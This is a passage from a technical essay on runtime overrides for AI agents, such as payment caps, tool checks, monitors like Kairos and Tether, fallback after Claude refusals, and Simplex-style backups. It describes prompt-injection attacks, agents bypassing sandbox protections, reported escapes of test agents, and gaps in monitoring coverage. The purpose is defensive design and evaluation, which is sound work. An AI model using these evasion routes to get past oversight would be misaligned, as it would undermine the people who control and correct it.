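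The check must also come immediately before execution, because the facts can change after the check. If the model requests two €3,000 transfers to a new supplier at the same moment, and the harness checks both before it updates the counter, each check finds a total of zero and both payments go through. The harness must therefore check and update the counter in one step that no other call can interrupt. A script carries a similar risk, because the agent might edit the file after the harness approves it. A person's approval can also become outdated. If the owner approves a payment at nine and presses stop at ten, the payment must not go out at eleven, so the harness must repeat its own checks after the approval.

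### Small checks that raised task success

Ray's gates prevented attacks, but the agent completed fewer tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a setting where checks helped the agent complete more. The setting was the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests under a written policy and another language model plays the customer. The booking tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a booking that isn't eligible for cancellation, get no error and report success. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

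Reddy and colleagues put four checks in front of the tools. Each is a short function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The checks use no language model and can't change the database. They reject:

- a cancellation, unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible
- a baggage change that misprices free bags or removes bags against the policy
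- any change to the number of passengers
- a change to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 50 tasks, 5 attempts each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Repeat with 15 new attempts per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Only the 26 tasks where a check fired | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| Only the 24 tasks where none fired | 46.7% | 51.7% |
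| GPT-5.2, 5 attempts per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The small gain on tasks where no check fired could be due to chance. The GPT-5.2 result is less certain than the others because nobody has repeated it, but it shows that a stronger model still attempted forbidden changes. The checks also made the small model more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

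Success could rise because the benchmark scores each attempt by the final state of the database. A forbidden change leaves the database wrong, so blocking it gives the agent another chance to get it right. This scoring also makes obeying the policy part of success. In some tasks the correct outcome is no change, so an agent can pass by being stopped. An owner who counted only paid invoices would probably see a smaller gain.

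The checks helped most when a customer lied. In one task, the customer invents facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The cancellation check uses only the booking record, so the customer's story can't affect it.

In another task, the agent repeatedly requested forbidden changes without finding a permitted way to help, and failed all five attempts. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, three tasks went worse when the checks were used. Reddy and colleagues also compared each refusal with the benchmark's solution to the task. The cancellation check was right in all 161 of its refusals, but the baggage check was right in only two of its 42. A deterministic check repeats the same error every time the same case comes up, so a builder should audit each check separately.

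Reddy and colleagues' removal test only weakly supports their conclusion that the cancellation check is responsible for almost all the improvement. When they dropped that check from a set of five, success fell by 2 points, much less than the 12 points gained by the set of four. Dropping any of the others raised success slightly. Some of these differences may be noise, and the checks may partly overlap.

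Where the tools already enforce the policy, extra checks add little. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, a forbidden call raises an error and changes nothing. Success was 62.5% without checks and 57.8% with them. The drop could be due to chance, though a bug in one check also blocked some corrected requests. If the owner of the office assistant controls the payment tool's code, they can put the cap inside the tool.

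The design fails open, meaning that the harness lets a call through if a check crashes. This keeps a bug from turning away airline customers. For payments, the owner should have the harness block the call instead, since paying an invoice late does less harm than paying one with no limit on the amount.

The experiment leaves some doubts. Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the same tasks they had in mind when they wrote them, and they didn't try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. The reasons given with the refusals may also have helped the agent, separately from the blocking. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. It was 30 points on eight tasks chosen because this kind of failure was common in them.

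### Two languages for writing rules

Four checks are easy to write as ordinary code. A company with dozens of rules may prefer to write them in a language that its administrators can read. AgentSpec and Progent both provide one.

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the payment to Bob, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or have the model examine its own plan and choose again. That last response isn't a hard override, because the model decides what happens next.

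Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the researchers' rules flagged 333 of those attempts. The rules flagged 91% if two categories are excluded because the agent's code did not contain the relevant fault, which is consistent with the reported "over 90%". The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary. With a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took less than 3 milliseconds on average.

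Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the rules would probably catch less in a new setting. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the examples. o1's rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code, but some were too narrow and others too broad. For example, o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a rule that banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant.

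Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. As in Cedar, a rule that forbids a call overrides any that allow it, and the harness blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model writes a fresh set of rules for each task, so the rules for "summarise my unread mail" would let the agent read mail but not send it. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones did not. Changes that permit no new calls take effect at once. Any other change needs approval, so an attacker who misleads the model can't use it to widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

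On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The approval step did not contribute to these reductions, because Shi and colleagues set it to accept every proposal, to imitate a careless user. The results mainly reflect how well the model wrote the rules. The initial rules alone, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything an attacker could influence, reduced the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

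Neither language has a built-in way to express the daily cap. A Progent rule applies to one call, so it can forbid a transfer of €6,000 but not two of €3,000, unless the model lowers the limit after the first payment, which would make the cap depend on a model again. An AgentSpec condition can use the history of the run, so a programmer could write one that adds up the earlier transfers. It would still miss payments from other runs that day unless it read a stored counter.

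### Holding an action until more is known

Suppose a supplier's email gives a new bank account, and the assistant requests a payment to that account. A minute later, the assistant opens the company's supplier file, which lists a different one. A gate that can only allow or block the payment has to decide before the assistant sees the file.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe a monitor that can also hold an action. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose connections to the outside all pass through the monitor. Whether the agent uses a tool, types a shell command or writes a script, the monitor receives the result as file operations and network requests. It handles each one as follows:

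1. If a rule forbids the action, refuse it.
2. Check whether the values that steer the action, such as the recipient, came from a trusted source.
3. Check whether the data it carries may go to that destination.
4. If it passes both checks, release it. Otherwise, hold it.

A held change to a file goes into a staging area, a copy of the files that only the agent can see. A held network request waits at the boundary while the agent gets a stand-in reply and carries on. Some requests can't wait, for instance when the agent needs the contents of a web page, so the monitor must get an immediate decision on those.

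Before a held action becomes irreversible, a language model or a person reviews it together with the user's task and what the agent has done since. The reviewer can release the action or discard it, but can't release anything that a rule has refused. In the example, the reviewer would see the conflicting account numbers and discard the payment. The monitor then has to notify the agent that the payment was not made, because the agent's context still contains the stand-in reply.

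Like an edit automaton, Kairos can suppress an action and insert it later, so it can enforce more policies than a gate that can only allow or block. Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both agent and reviewer, and ran Progent under the same conditions.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
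| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| Kairos, refusing whatever it would hold | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% |

They ran each configuration once, so the small rise in completed tasks is probably chance. Progent did worse here than in Shi and colleagues' tests, which used a different model and set-up. The rules released 83% of actions in harmless runs without involving the reviewer, which kept token use down. The agent and reviewer together used 17.7% more tokens than an undefended agent in harmless runs and 33.6% more under attack. The monitor itself added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and 1 millisecond to each request.

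Open-ended tasks, in which the agent discovers the steps as it goes, were harder. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that had to continue past one held action succeeded 90% as often as usual, and those with two or more held actions succeeded 62% as often. Progent let through equally few attacks on AgentDyn, but its agent completed only 6.7% of tasks even without an attack. In a third benchmark, an attacker rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. This worked in 8.8% of cases against Kairos, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that still worked were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the reviewer mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

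It isn't clear how much of Kairos's success comes from waiting. The strict version in the table removes both the delay and the reviewer, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A reviewer who ruled on every doubtful action immediately might have done nearly as well. Hempel and colleagues note that no existing benchmark builds an attack out of individually harmless steps, which is the case where waiting should help most.

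The benchmarks also simulate their tools inside one program, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos through an adapter instead of the virtual machine. The adapter passed tool names and arguments to the monitor. The monitor wouldn't have these at the real boundary, so more actions might need review there.

Kairos traces where a value came from by comparing text, ignoring spaces and capitalisation. If the agent rewrites a trusted account number in another format, the monitor fails to match it and holds the payment. If the agent encodes secret data before sending it, the monitor may miss the leak. The prototype also keeps only one group of held actions open at a time, and it must decide on that group before the agent sends any request that changes something elsewhere. Nearly all of an office assistant's actions are such requests, so the prototype would often have to decide on a held payment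 before any later evidence arrived.

### When the tool is a shell

Rules for typed tools are fairly easy to write because the call contains the facts the rule needs to check, such as the account and amount in a transfer request. Shell commands are harder to check because a command like "python report.py" doesn't show which files the program will read or where it will send them. A rule that looks for a particular upload command misses a script that uploads the files another way. The harness could run the command to see what it does, but the data might already have been sent by then.

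*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) solves this with a trial run. Its monitor runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, so the real files don't change, and holds outgoing network requests. It records the system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to an address. It then translates these calls into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the rules permit every action, the monitor saves the file changes and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

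The rules can refer to three things that the monitor keeps track of: how sensitive the material in the agent's context is, whether the agent has administrator rights, and a label for each file and network address. One of Sistla and colleagues' examples shows why this memory matters:

1. The agent uploads report.txt to an outside site. The file has the label "public", so the monitor allows it.
2. The agent copies servers.csv, a sensitive inventory, over report.txt. The monitor allows this too, but report.txt now has the label "sensitive".
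3. The agent repeats the upload command from the first step, letter for letter. The monitor refuses it.

A rule based only on the command would treat both uploads the same way. Schneider's cruder rule, which forbids sending after reading a file, would also block uploading an unrelated public file, which Tether permits.

The "verified" in Tether's full title refers to proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Some of the proofs show that the rule language follows deny-overrides and that a refused action leaves the monitor's records unchanged, as the discard step in the cycle requires. Others cover the 24 rules used in the tests and show, for example, that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's context, however many actions the agent takes. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write these proofs, which is safe because Lean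 rejects any faulty step.

The proofs cover the 11 kinds of action, but not the translation of system calls into those actions. If the translation missed a way of copying a file, the copy would keep the wrong label even though every theorem would still be true. Sistla and colleagues looked for such gaps with randomly generated chains of file operations and with an agent instructed to bypass the protections. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed problems such as the handling of hard links, which give one file a second name. The agent had only ten tasks, so other gaps may well remain.

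They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, some of them side effects of installing software. Another 17 came from commands that search every file for a word. These commands also open the secret files, so the monitor treats the agent as having read them and blocks what it does next.

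The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether can follow from start to finish. It can't yet trace programs that keep running in the background, or the contents of databases, though it can block both. Some harm, such as a malicious change to a file the agent is allowed to edit, also leaves no sign in the system calls. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other are beyond any formal monitor for this reason. They also refined the rules on recorded runs from these benchmarks until few harmless runs were blocked, so a company with different work should expect more false alarms at first.

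Tether doesn't yet keep counts, so the owner of the office assistant couldn't use it to enforce the €5,000 cap. A typed payment tool with one counter enforces the cap in a few lines of code.

### What each design costs in blocked work

The owner can avoid most of these difficulties by giving the assistant typed tools for mail and payments and no shell, as long as the assistant has no other way to reach the bank. The assistant then can't do anything the tools don't cover, such as converting an unusual file from a supplier. If such jobs are common, a separate agent could do them in a sandbox with no network access or payment tool. The rules for that sandbox can be short, because it contains little worth stealing or breaking.

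Rules without memory are the simplest to test, and they are enough for a list of approved recipients. The cap needs a counter, which won't block legitimate payments as long as its total is right. Labels that follow data block more legitimate actions because they spread. If the assistant reads the payroll file to answer the owner's question, a strict rule would stop it from writing to suppliers for the rest of the run. Starting a new run for each task limits this problem, since the new context contains nothing from the payroll file.

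Refusing doubtful actions at once is easy to build but can prevent a lot of work. Kairos's strict version completed about half as many tasks. Holding the actions for review recovers much of that work if the agent can continue without the result and the reviewer is good. While a €3,000 transfer is waiting, the harness should count it towards that supplier's capped total, or the assistant could request a second transfer that passes. When the reviewer releases the transfer, the harness has to check the cap again, because a payment held past midnight counts towards the next day's total.

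## What the system does after an override

Stopping after an override is safe only if the stopped state stays safe until someone or something else takes over. When the harness refuses a payment, the money stays in the company's account and the office assistant can safely do nothing. But suppose the assistant has to send 20 salaries on payday, the bank accepts payments until 4 p.m., and an override halts the assistant at 11 a.m., after the twelfth salary. The halt does no harm at first, but if the other eight salaries are still unsent at 4 p.m., eight employees go without pay.

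### A simple controller behind a capable one

Control engineers had to deal with this problem early, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. One of their standard solutions is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains in detail. A capable primary controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, normally runs the system, although nobody has proved that its commands are safe. A much simpler controller that engineers trust serves as the backup. A monitor watches the system and switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover.

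Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, write the switching rule roughly as follows:

action taken = desired action, if the predicted next state is in S

action taken = backup action, otherwise

The safe set S contains the states from which the system's controls can keep it within its limits indefinitely. It is usually smaller than the set of states that are within those limits now.

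For example, take a car that drives towards a wall at 20 metres a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so the safe set at that speed starts 25 metres from the wall. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks:

1. At 28 metres, the predicted next position is 26 metres. The backup could still stop the car from there, so the monitor lets the driver continue.
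2. At 26 metres, the predicted next position is 24 metres, which is too close. The monitor applies the brakes now, and the car stops a metre from the wall.

A monitor that only predicted whether the next step would hit the wall would have braked at 2 metres.

The harness doesn't need this kind of foresight to enforce the €5,000 cap, because refusing a payment keeps a permitted total within the cap. Meeting the 4 p.m. payday deadline requires planning ahead. If the finance manager takes 90 minutes to pay the remaining salaries by hand, the safe set ends at 2:30 p.m., and the harness should hand over then even if the assistant has done nothing wrong. A short script that pays fixed amounts from an approved list might finish in a minute, so with the script as backup the assistant could continue until shortly before 4 p.m.

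A better backup therefore gives the primary controller more freedom. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) let the monitor choose among several backups. They warn that if a designer underestimates what the backup can recover from, the monitor will switch away from the better primary controller too early. In their robot, choosing a backup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the time between commands.

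### When nobody can prove the backup safe

Some jobs have no backup simple enough to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the need for one by checking a complete escape plan at every step:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere the system can stay safely, such as parked at the side of the road.
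3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the one in storage. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the old plan stays.
4. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan. If only one command is left, the system repeats it indefinitely.

The system starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces each plan only with another safe one, so every command that runs is safe, whatever the two controllers propose. In one of Mehmood and colleagues' simulations, neural networks flew 15 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks had sole control, but with the decision module all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

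The guarantee depends on a correct decision module and an accurate model of the system. Jäger and colleagues object that a small processor can fail to finish so much checking by the deadline. If that happens, the system follows its stored plan, which reduces performance but not safety, provided that the timeout works.

The office harness could use the same idea on payday by keeping a checked list of unpaid salaries. If the assistant failed at any point, the script would pay the salaries still on the list. For open-ended work with a shell, nobody has a model accurate enough to simulate the plan.

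### Switching back

Near the edge of the safe set, a monitor can switch rapidly back and forth between the main controller and the backup. This chatter wears out machinery, and Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. One remedy is hysteresis, using different thresholds for switching to the backup and switching back. For instance, a harness might switch to its fallback when a risk score reaches 0.7 and return only when the score falls below 0.4. Another remedy is a minimum dwell time after each switch, during which the harness doesn't switch again.

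Neither remedy fully suits a language model. A car's monitor measures the distance to the wall, which doesn't depend on who is driving, but a risk score for text depends on which model wrote it. The score may drop after a switch only because the fallback model is behaving well, and the original model could resume the forbidden action as soon as it returns. The harness should therefore wait for a change in the task or context, such as the removal of a malicious email, before switching back.

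### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the Simplex architecture to a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, but he was unconscious and couldn't respond. Yue's three messages to her agent similarly depended on the agent's cooperation. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground without the pilot's help.

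The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path, with a safety margin, meets the ground, the recovery begins. It ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. The F-16 has only one recovery manoeuvre, which makes the recovery easy for engineers to verify and for pilots to understand.

Hobbs and colleagues list Auto GCAS's requirements in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. The order mattered because pilots can turn the system off, and one pilot predicted that a single false recovery would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that a recovery counts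 as a nuisance unless it starts within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, and Auto GCAS must not start one if a system it relies on has failed. An override can therefore have hard priority over the controller it guards against and still let a person cancel it. An alert pilot who sees that the recovery is wrong can cancel it, but an unconscious pilot can't.

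Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. An earlier AFRL count, in which the latest confirmed save was in July 2020, gives 11 and 10. The lower numbers are probably just older. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from flying a working F-16 into the ground, but confirming that percentage would also require the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent. Both organisations helped to develop Auto GCAS, but the saves are good evidence that an automatic override can work when its recovery is simple and it acts rarely.

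An aircraft can need two recoveries at once, for example when it is about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone. Ravaioli and colleagues' software can chain several filters in order of increasing priority, so that the highest-priority filter acts last and corrects the output of all the others. Its correction may break a lower-priority rule. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a system that handles the most urgent danger first might avoid the ground but enter the no-fly zone. A system that considers both dangers together might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, though it costs much more to build.

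### What happens after Claude refuses

Language models have fallbacks too. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as of November 2026, when a safety classifier stops one of the newer Claude models, the harness receives a response with HTTP status 200, which signals success. The response has the stop reason "refusal" and usually names a category, such as "cyber" for possible help with hacking. The harness should treat any text the model had already written as incomplete and discard it.

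Because the refusal isn't an error, a harness that checks only for errors will miss it. Suppose the office assistant has Claude inspect attachments for malicious code. Dangerous attachments are the most likely to trigger a refusal. If the refusal comes before any output, the reply is empty, and a poorly written harness might record that as "nothing found".

A developer can have the API, the interface through which programs use Claude, retry a refused request on another model. The developer either accepts Anthropic's recommended fallback for each category or names up to three models, which the API tries in order. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to explain a suspicious script, the assistant runs on Claude Fable 5, and its fallback is Claude Opus 4.8. If the classifier refuses before any output, the request proceeds as follows:

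1. The API sends the same request to Opus 4.8.
2. The reply begins with a marker that names both models and the category "cyber".
3. Opus 4.8's answer follows, and the response lists Opus 4.8 as the model that produced it.

The owner waits for both attempts but sees one reply. If the classifier refuses halfway through a reply that the owner is reading as it arrives, the sequence is different:

1. The API ends Fable 5's unfinished text and inserts the marker.
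2. It gives Opus 4.8 the text written so far.
3. Opus 4.8 continues from where that text breaks off.

When a classifier stops a streamed reply partway, the harness keeps the partial text because the rest of the answer depends on it. This is convenient for the reader, but the fallback model, Opus 4.8, then continues the reply that the classifier stopped. A cautious builder can turn streaming off, so that the API leaves out the partial text and Opus 4.8 answers without seeing it.

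Only text passes from one model to the other. If Fable 5 had requested a payment before the refusal, Opus 4.8 would have no record of the request. A harness that runs tool calls as soon as they arrive could therefore make the same payment twice, once for each model. Anthropic tells developers to remove tool calls made before the refusal from the conversation before the next turn. The harness should also wait until a reply is complete before running its tool calls.

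The fallback model isn't a trusted backup in the Simplex sense, because nobody has proved its output safe. Anthropic sets safeguards according to each model's capabilities, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a question that a stronger one may not. If the fallback also refuses, the API tries the next model on the list. If the last model refuses, the API returns a refusal, which is the only part of the chain simple enough to trust completely.

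The chain also ends in a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded. The API skips the attempt and returns the original refusal, along with a suggested model that the harness can try directly. This fails closed, but a company that expects many refusals has to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model. If the first model is overloaded, the API doesn't try the fallback and the harness gets an error.

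After a fallback, the API sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the model that answered, for about an hour. This prevents repeated switching between models and saves the cost of attempts that would probably fail again. But if a question about a suspicious script triggers a fallback and the owner continues in the same conversation, the weaker model can end up processing the afternoon's invoices. The owner should therefore test the whole job on the fallback model too. Those later turns carry no marker, so the harness has to read the model's name in each response. The routing isn't guaranteed, and the original model may return at any time.

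Falling back to a weaker model is the right response to only some refusals. When a request asks the model to reproduce its private reasoning, Anthropic tells developers to reword the prompt instead of using a fallback. Anthropic charges for a refusal before any output only in categories where it measures few false alarms. "Cyber" isn't one of those categories, which suggests that cyber refusals are among the least reliable.

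### Starting again

If no fallback takes over, the harness has to change the context before it continues, because the classifier would otherwise process the same text again. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, refusals will continue until the harness removes or rephrases the turn that caused the refusal, or clears the conversation.

An agent that has been acting on real accounts needs more than a shorter conversation. When the harness restarts the office assistant after the halt on payday, it should work in this order:

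1. Ask the bank which payments it accepted. The harness records each payment before sending it, so its records may include a salary that never left.
2. Cancel queued messages and any tool calls that haven't run.
3. Remove whatever caused the override, for example an email that told the assistant to pay someone else.
4. Start a new context with the original task, the standing rules and a short notice of what has happened.

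The harness should write the notice from its own records, because the model can't determine whether the bank accepted its last request. A useful notice might read: "Twelve salaries went out. The thirteenth did not. Do not contact the supplier Novak." The notice should also state whether the model is allowed to try again. Otherwise, the model might spend the rest of the run looking for another way to do what the harness refused.

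How much of the reason a notice should include depends on the check. Telling the assistant that €2,000 remains for today lets it plan within the cap. Quoting the exact phrase a judge objected to is riskier, because the assistant could reword the phrase and send the same personal data.

Designers also have to decide what ends an override. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the danger has passed, from latched systems, which wait for a separate condition, such as a person's decision after looking into the problem. The cap can be unlatched, since the harness checks every payment and one refusal is no reason to block the next supplier's payment. The stop signal must be latched, and whoever releases it should know why it was given and be able to see the state of the accounts. The release has to reach the harness through a channel the model can't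 use.

A latched stop also needs an alarm. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. Two fields report this, but one can contain the value for a normal ending and the other can be empty, so the harness has to check both. Otherwise a refusal on payday could look like a finished job, and the owner might not find out until an employee reports not being paid.

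### MCAS, an override that was wrong

All of this assumes that the override was justified. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to act when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard.

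According to FAA (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft, the trouble began in the same way on both flights and then fed on itself:

1. One angle-of-attack sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS used only that sensor, so it pushed the nose down.
2. The pilots corrected this with a switch on the controls. Releasing the switch reset MCAS.
3. Five seconds later the reading was still high, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.
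4. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate by pulling back on the controls.

The aircraft had a second sensor and a warning for when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure while work on the software continued. The second aircraft crashed four months later. How much the pilots contributed is still disputed. Ethiopia's investigators blamed only Boeing, and according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), American and French investigators harshly criticised Ethiopia's report. The case for redesigning MCAS holds either way, because the FAA concluded that safety after such a failure must not depend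 on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

Boeing changed the software so that MCAS uses both sensors. Once MCAS has acted on an angle that is too high, it cannot act again until the angle returns to normal. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that the pilots always keep enough control. A separate monitor now stops faulty stabiliser commands.

The testing was also inadequate. Reuters reported that a panel of international regulators found the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Testing a single nose-down command wouldn't have shown what happened when a false reading, the reset and the fixed increments combined.

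An override should have no more power than its evidence supports. This matters most for overrides that take action themselves. An override that only blocks can usually fail closed, because a blocked action, such as a payment, can go through later. An override that acts should do nothing and raise an alarm when its own inputs are unreliable, as Auto GCAS does.

In the office assistant, the fraud alert is the override most like MCAS, because it makes the assistant ask the bank to recall a payment. Suppose the owner has two independent sources of alerts, each of which wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000 and misses one fraud in 20.

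| Rule | Honest payments flagged | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one source | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Act if either source gives an alert | About 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Act only if both agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10 |

The owner can use different rules for different actions. An alert from either source could block further payments to the account, because a mistake would only cause a delay. A recall could require alerts from both, since taking back an employee's salary by mistake does more harm. The table assumes the two sources make mistakes independently. If both use the same data, they may raise the same false alarms, and requiring both could flag as many as 1 in 1,000 honest payments, the same rate as one source alone.

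The other corrections to MCAS apply here. The harness should request only one recall per payment, however often the alert repeats. It should also limit the total it can recall in a day without a person's approval, so that a faulty feed can't reverse the whole payroll. The owner, but not the model, must be able to switch the recalls off.

### Halting, degrading or asking a person

The system should halt when nothing gets worse while it waits. Degrading means continuing with a weaker model, fewer tools or a fixed script, and it works for tasks that have a deadline or are only partly affected by the fault. A person should take over when the decision needs knowledge or authority that the harness lacks and there is enough time.

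| Event | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The owner presses stop during a deletion | Halt | The remaining mail is safe where it is |
| The check for personal data crashes | Send mail only to approved recipients | That mail doesn't need the check |
| A supplier's bank details have changed | Hold the payment and ask a person | A phone call can settle it, and the payment can wait |
| The model fails halfway through the payroll | Run the payroll script | The deadline is close and the amounts are fixed |

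The payroll script should not start if the owner himself pressed stop, because he may have noticed a mistake in the salaries. The screen should instead show him that eight payments are outstanding and that the bank closes at 4 p.m.

Designers tend to name a person as the fallback without checking that the person could act in time. The condition is

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

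The finance manager needs 90 minutes to pay the remaining salaries by hand. She might also take half an hour to see the alert and another half hour to work out who has been paid, so the harness has to alert her by 1:30 p.m., an hour earlier than if she needed time only for the payments.

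## Whether the model's own output can defeat the override

When the harness refuses a payment because it would take a supplier over the €5,000 cap, the model can't reverse the refusal by arguing. But its output can still defeat an override by causing an effect that bypasses the check or by changing the override's settings. It can also mislead a checker that is a language model or a classifier, and later output can exploit what earlier refusals revealed. A misleading email or an ordinary mistake can lead to the same output even if the model isn't hostile.

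### Effects that never reach the check

An override can only stop actions that pass through it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had escaped their intended environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Complete mediation, which means checking every action, prevents actions from bypassing the override, but the builder first has to find every route an action could take.

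*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight places to put a control, and shows which paths each placement covers. In the table, a tool server is a program that offers tools to the agent, and a gateway is a separate program that relays requests to tool servers. The kernel is the core of the operating system and opens files and network connections for every other program.

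| Placement of the control | Paths checked | Blocked by other means | Depends on the set-up | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for tool servers on the network | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with other network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers behind the gateway too | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission rules | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
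| Permission rules plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths miss every placement below the kernel:

- file and network operations that a tool inside the harness carries out directly
- requests through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler or another service to run later
- background processes that continue after the tool call has ended
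- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

Toyoda and colleagues may judge direct file operations too harshly. Their example is the tools Claude Code uses to read and edit files, and a harness can check a call to such a tool before running it. They also conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds no coverage. This is true of the five paths but too strong as a general claim, because permission rules miss direct network connections, which a gateway would stop if other connections were blocked.

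Toyoda and colleagues derived most of the table by reasoning about the designs. Their experiment tested only four of the 15 paths: calls to tool servers over the network, calls to local tool servers, direct operations and direct network connections. They replayed the same 15 actions in each set-up, without a language model, while a separate sensor recorded what the kernel did. They checked each control's log against the kernel records, which they treated as the truth. They counted an action as refused only if it left no trace in the kernel records.

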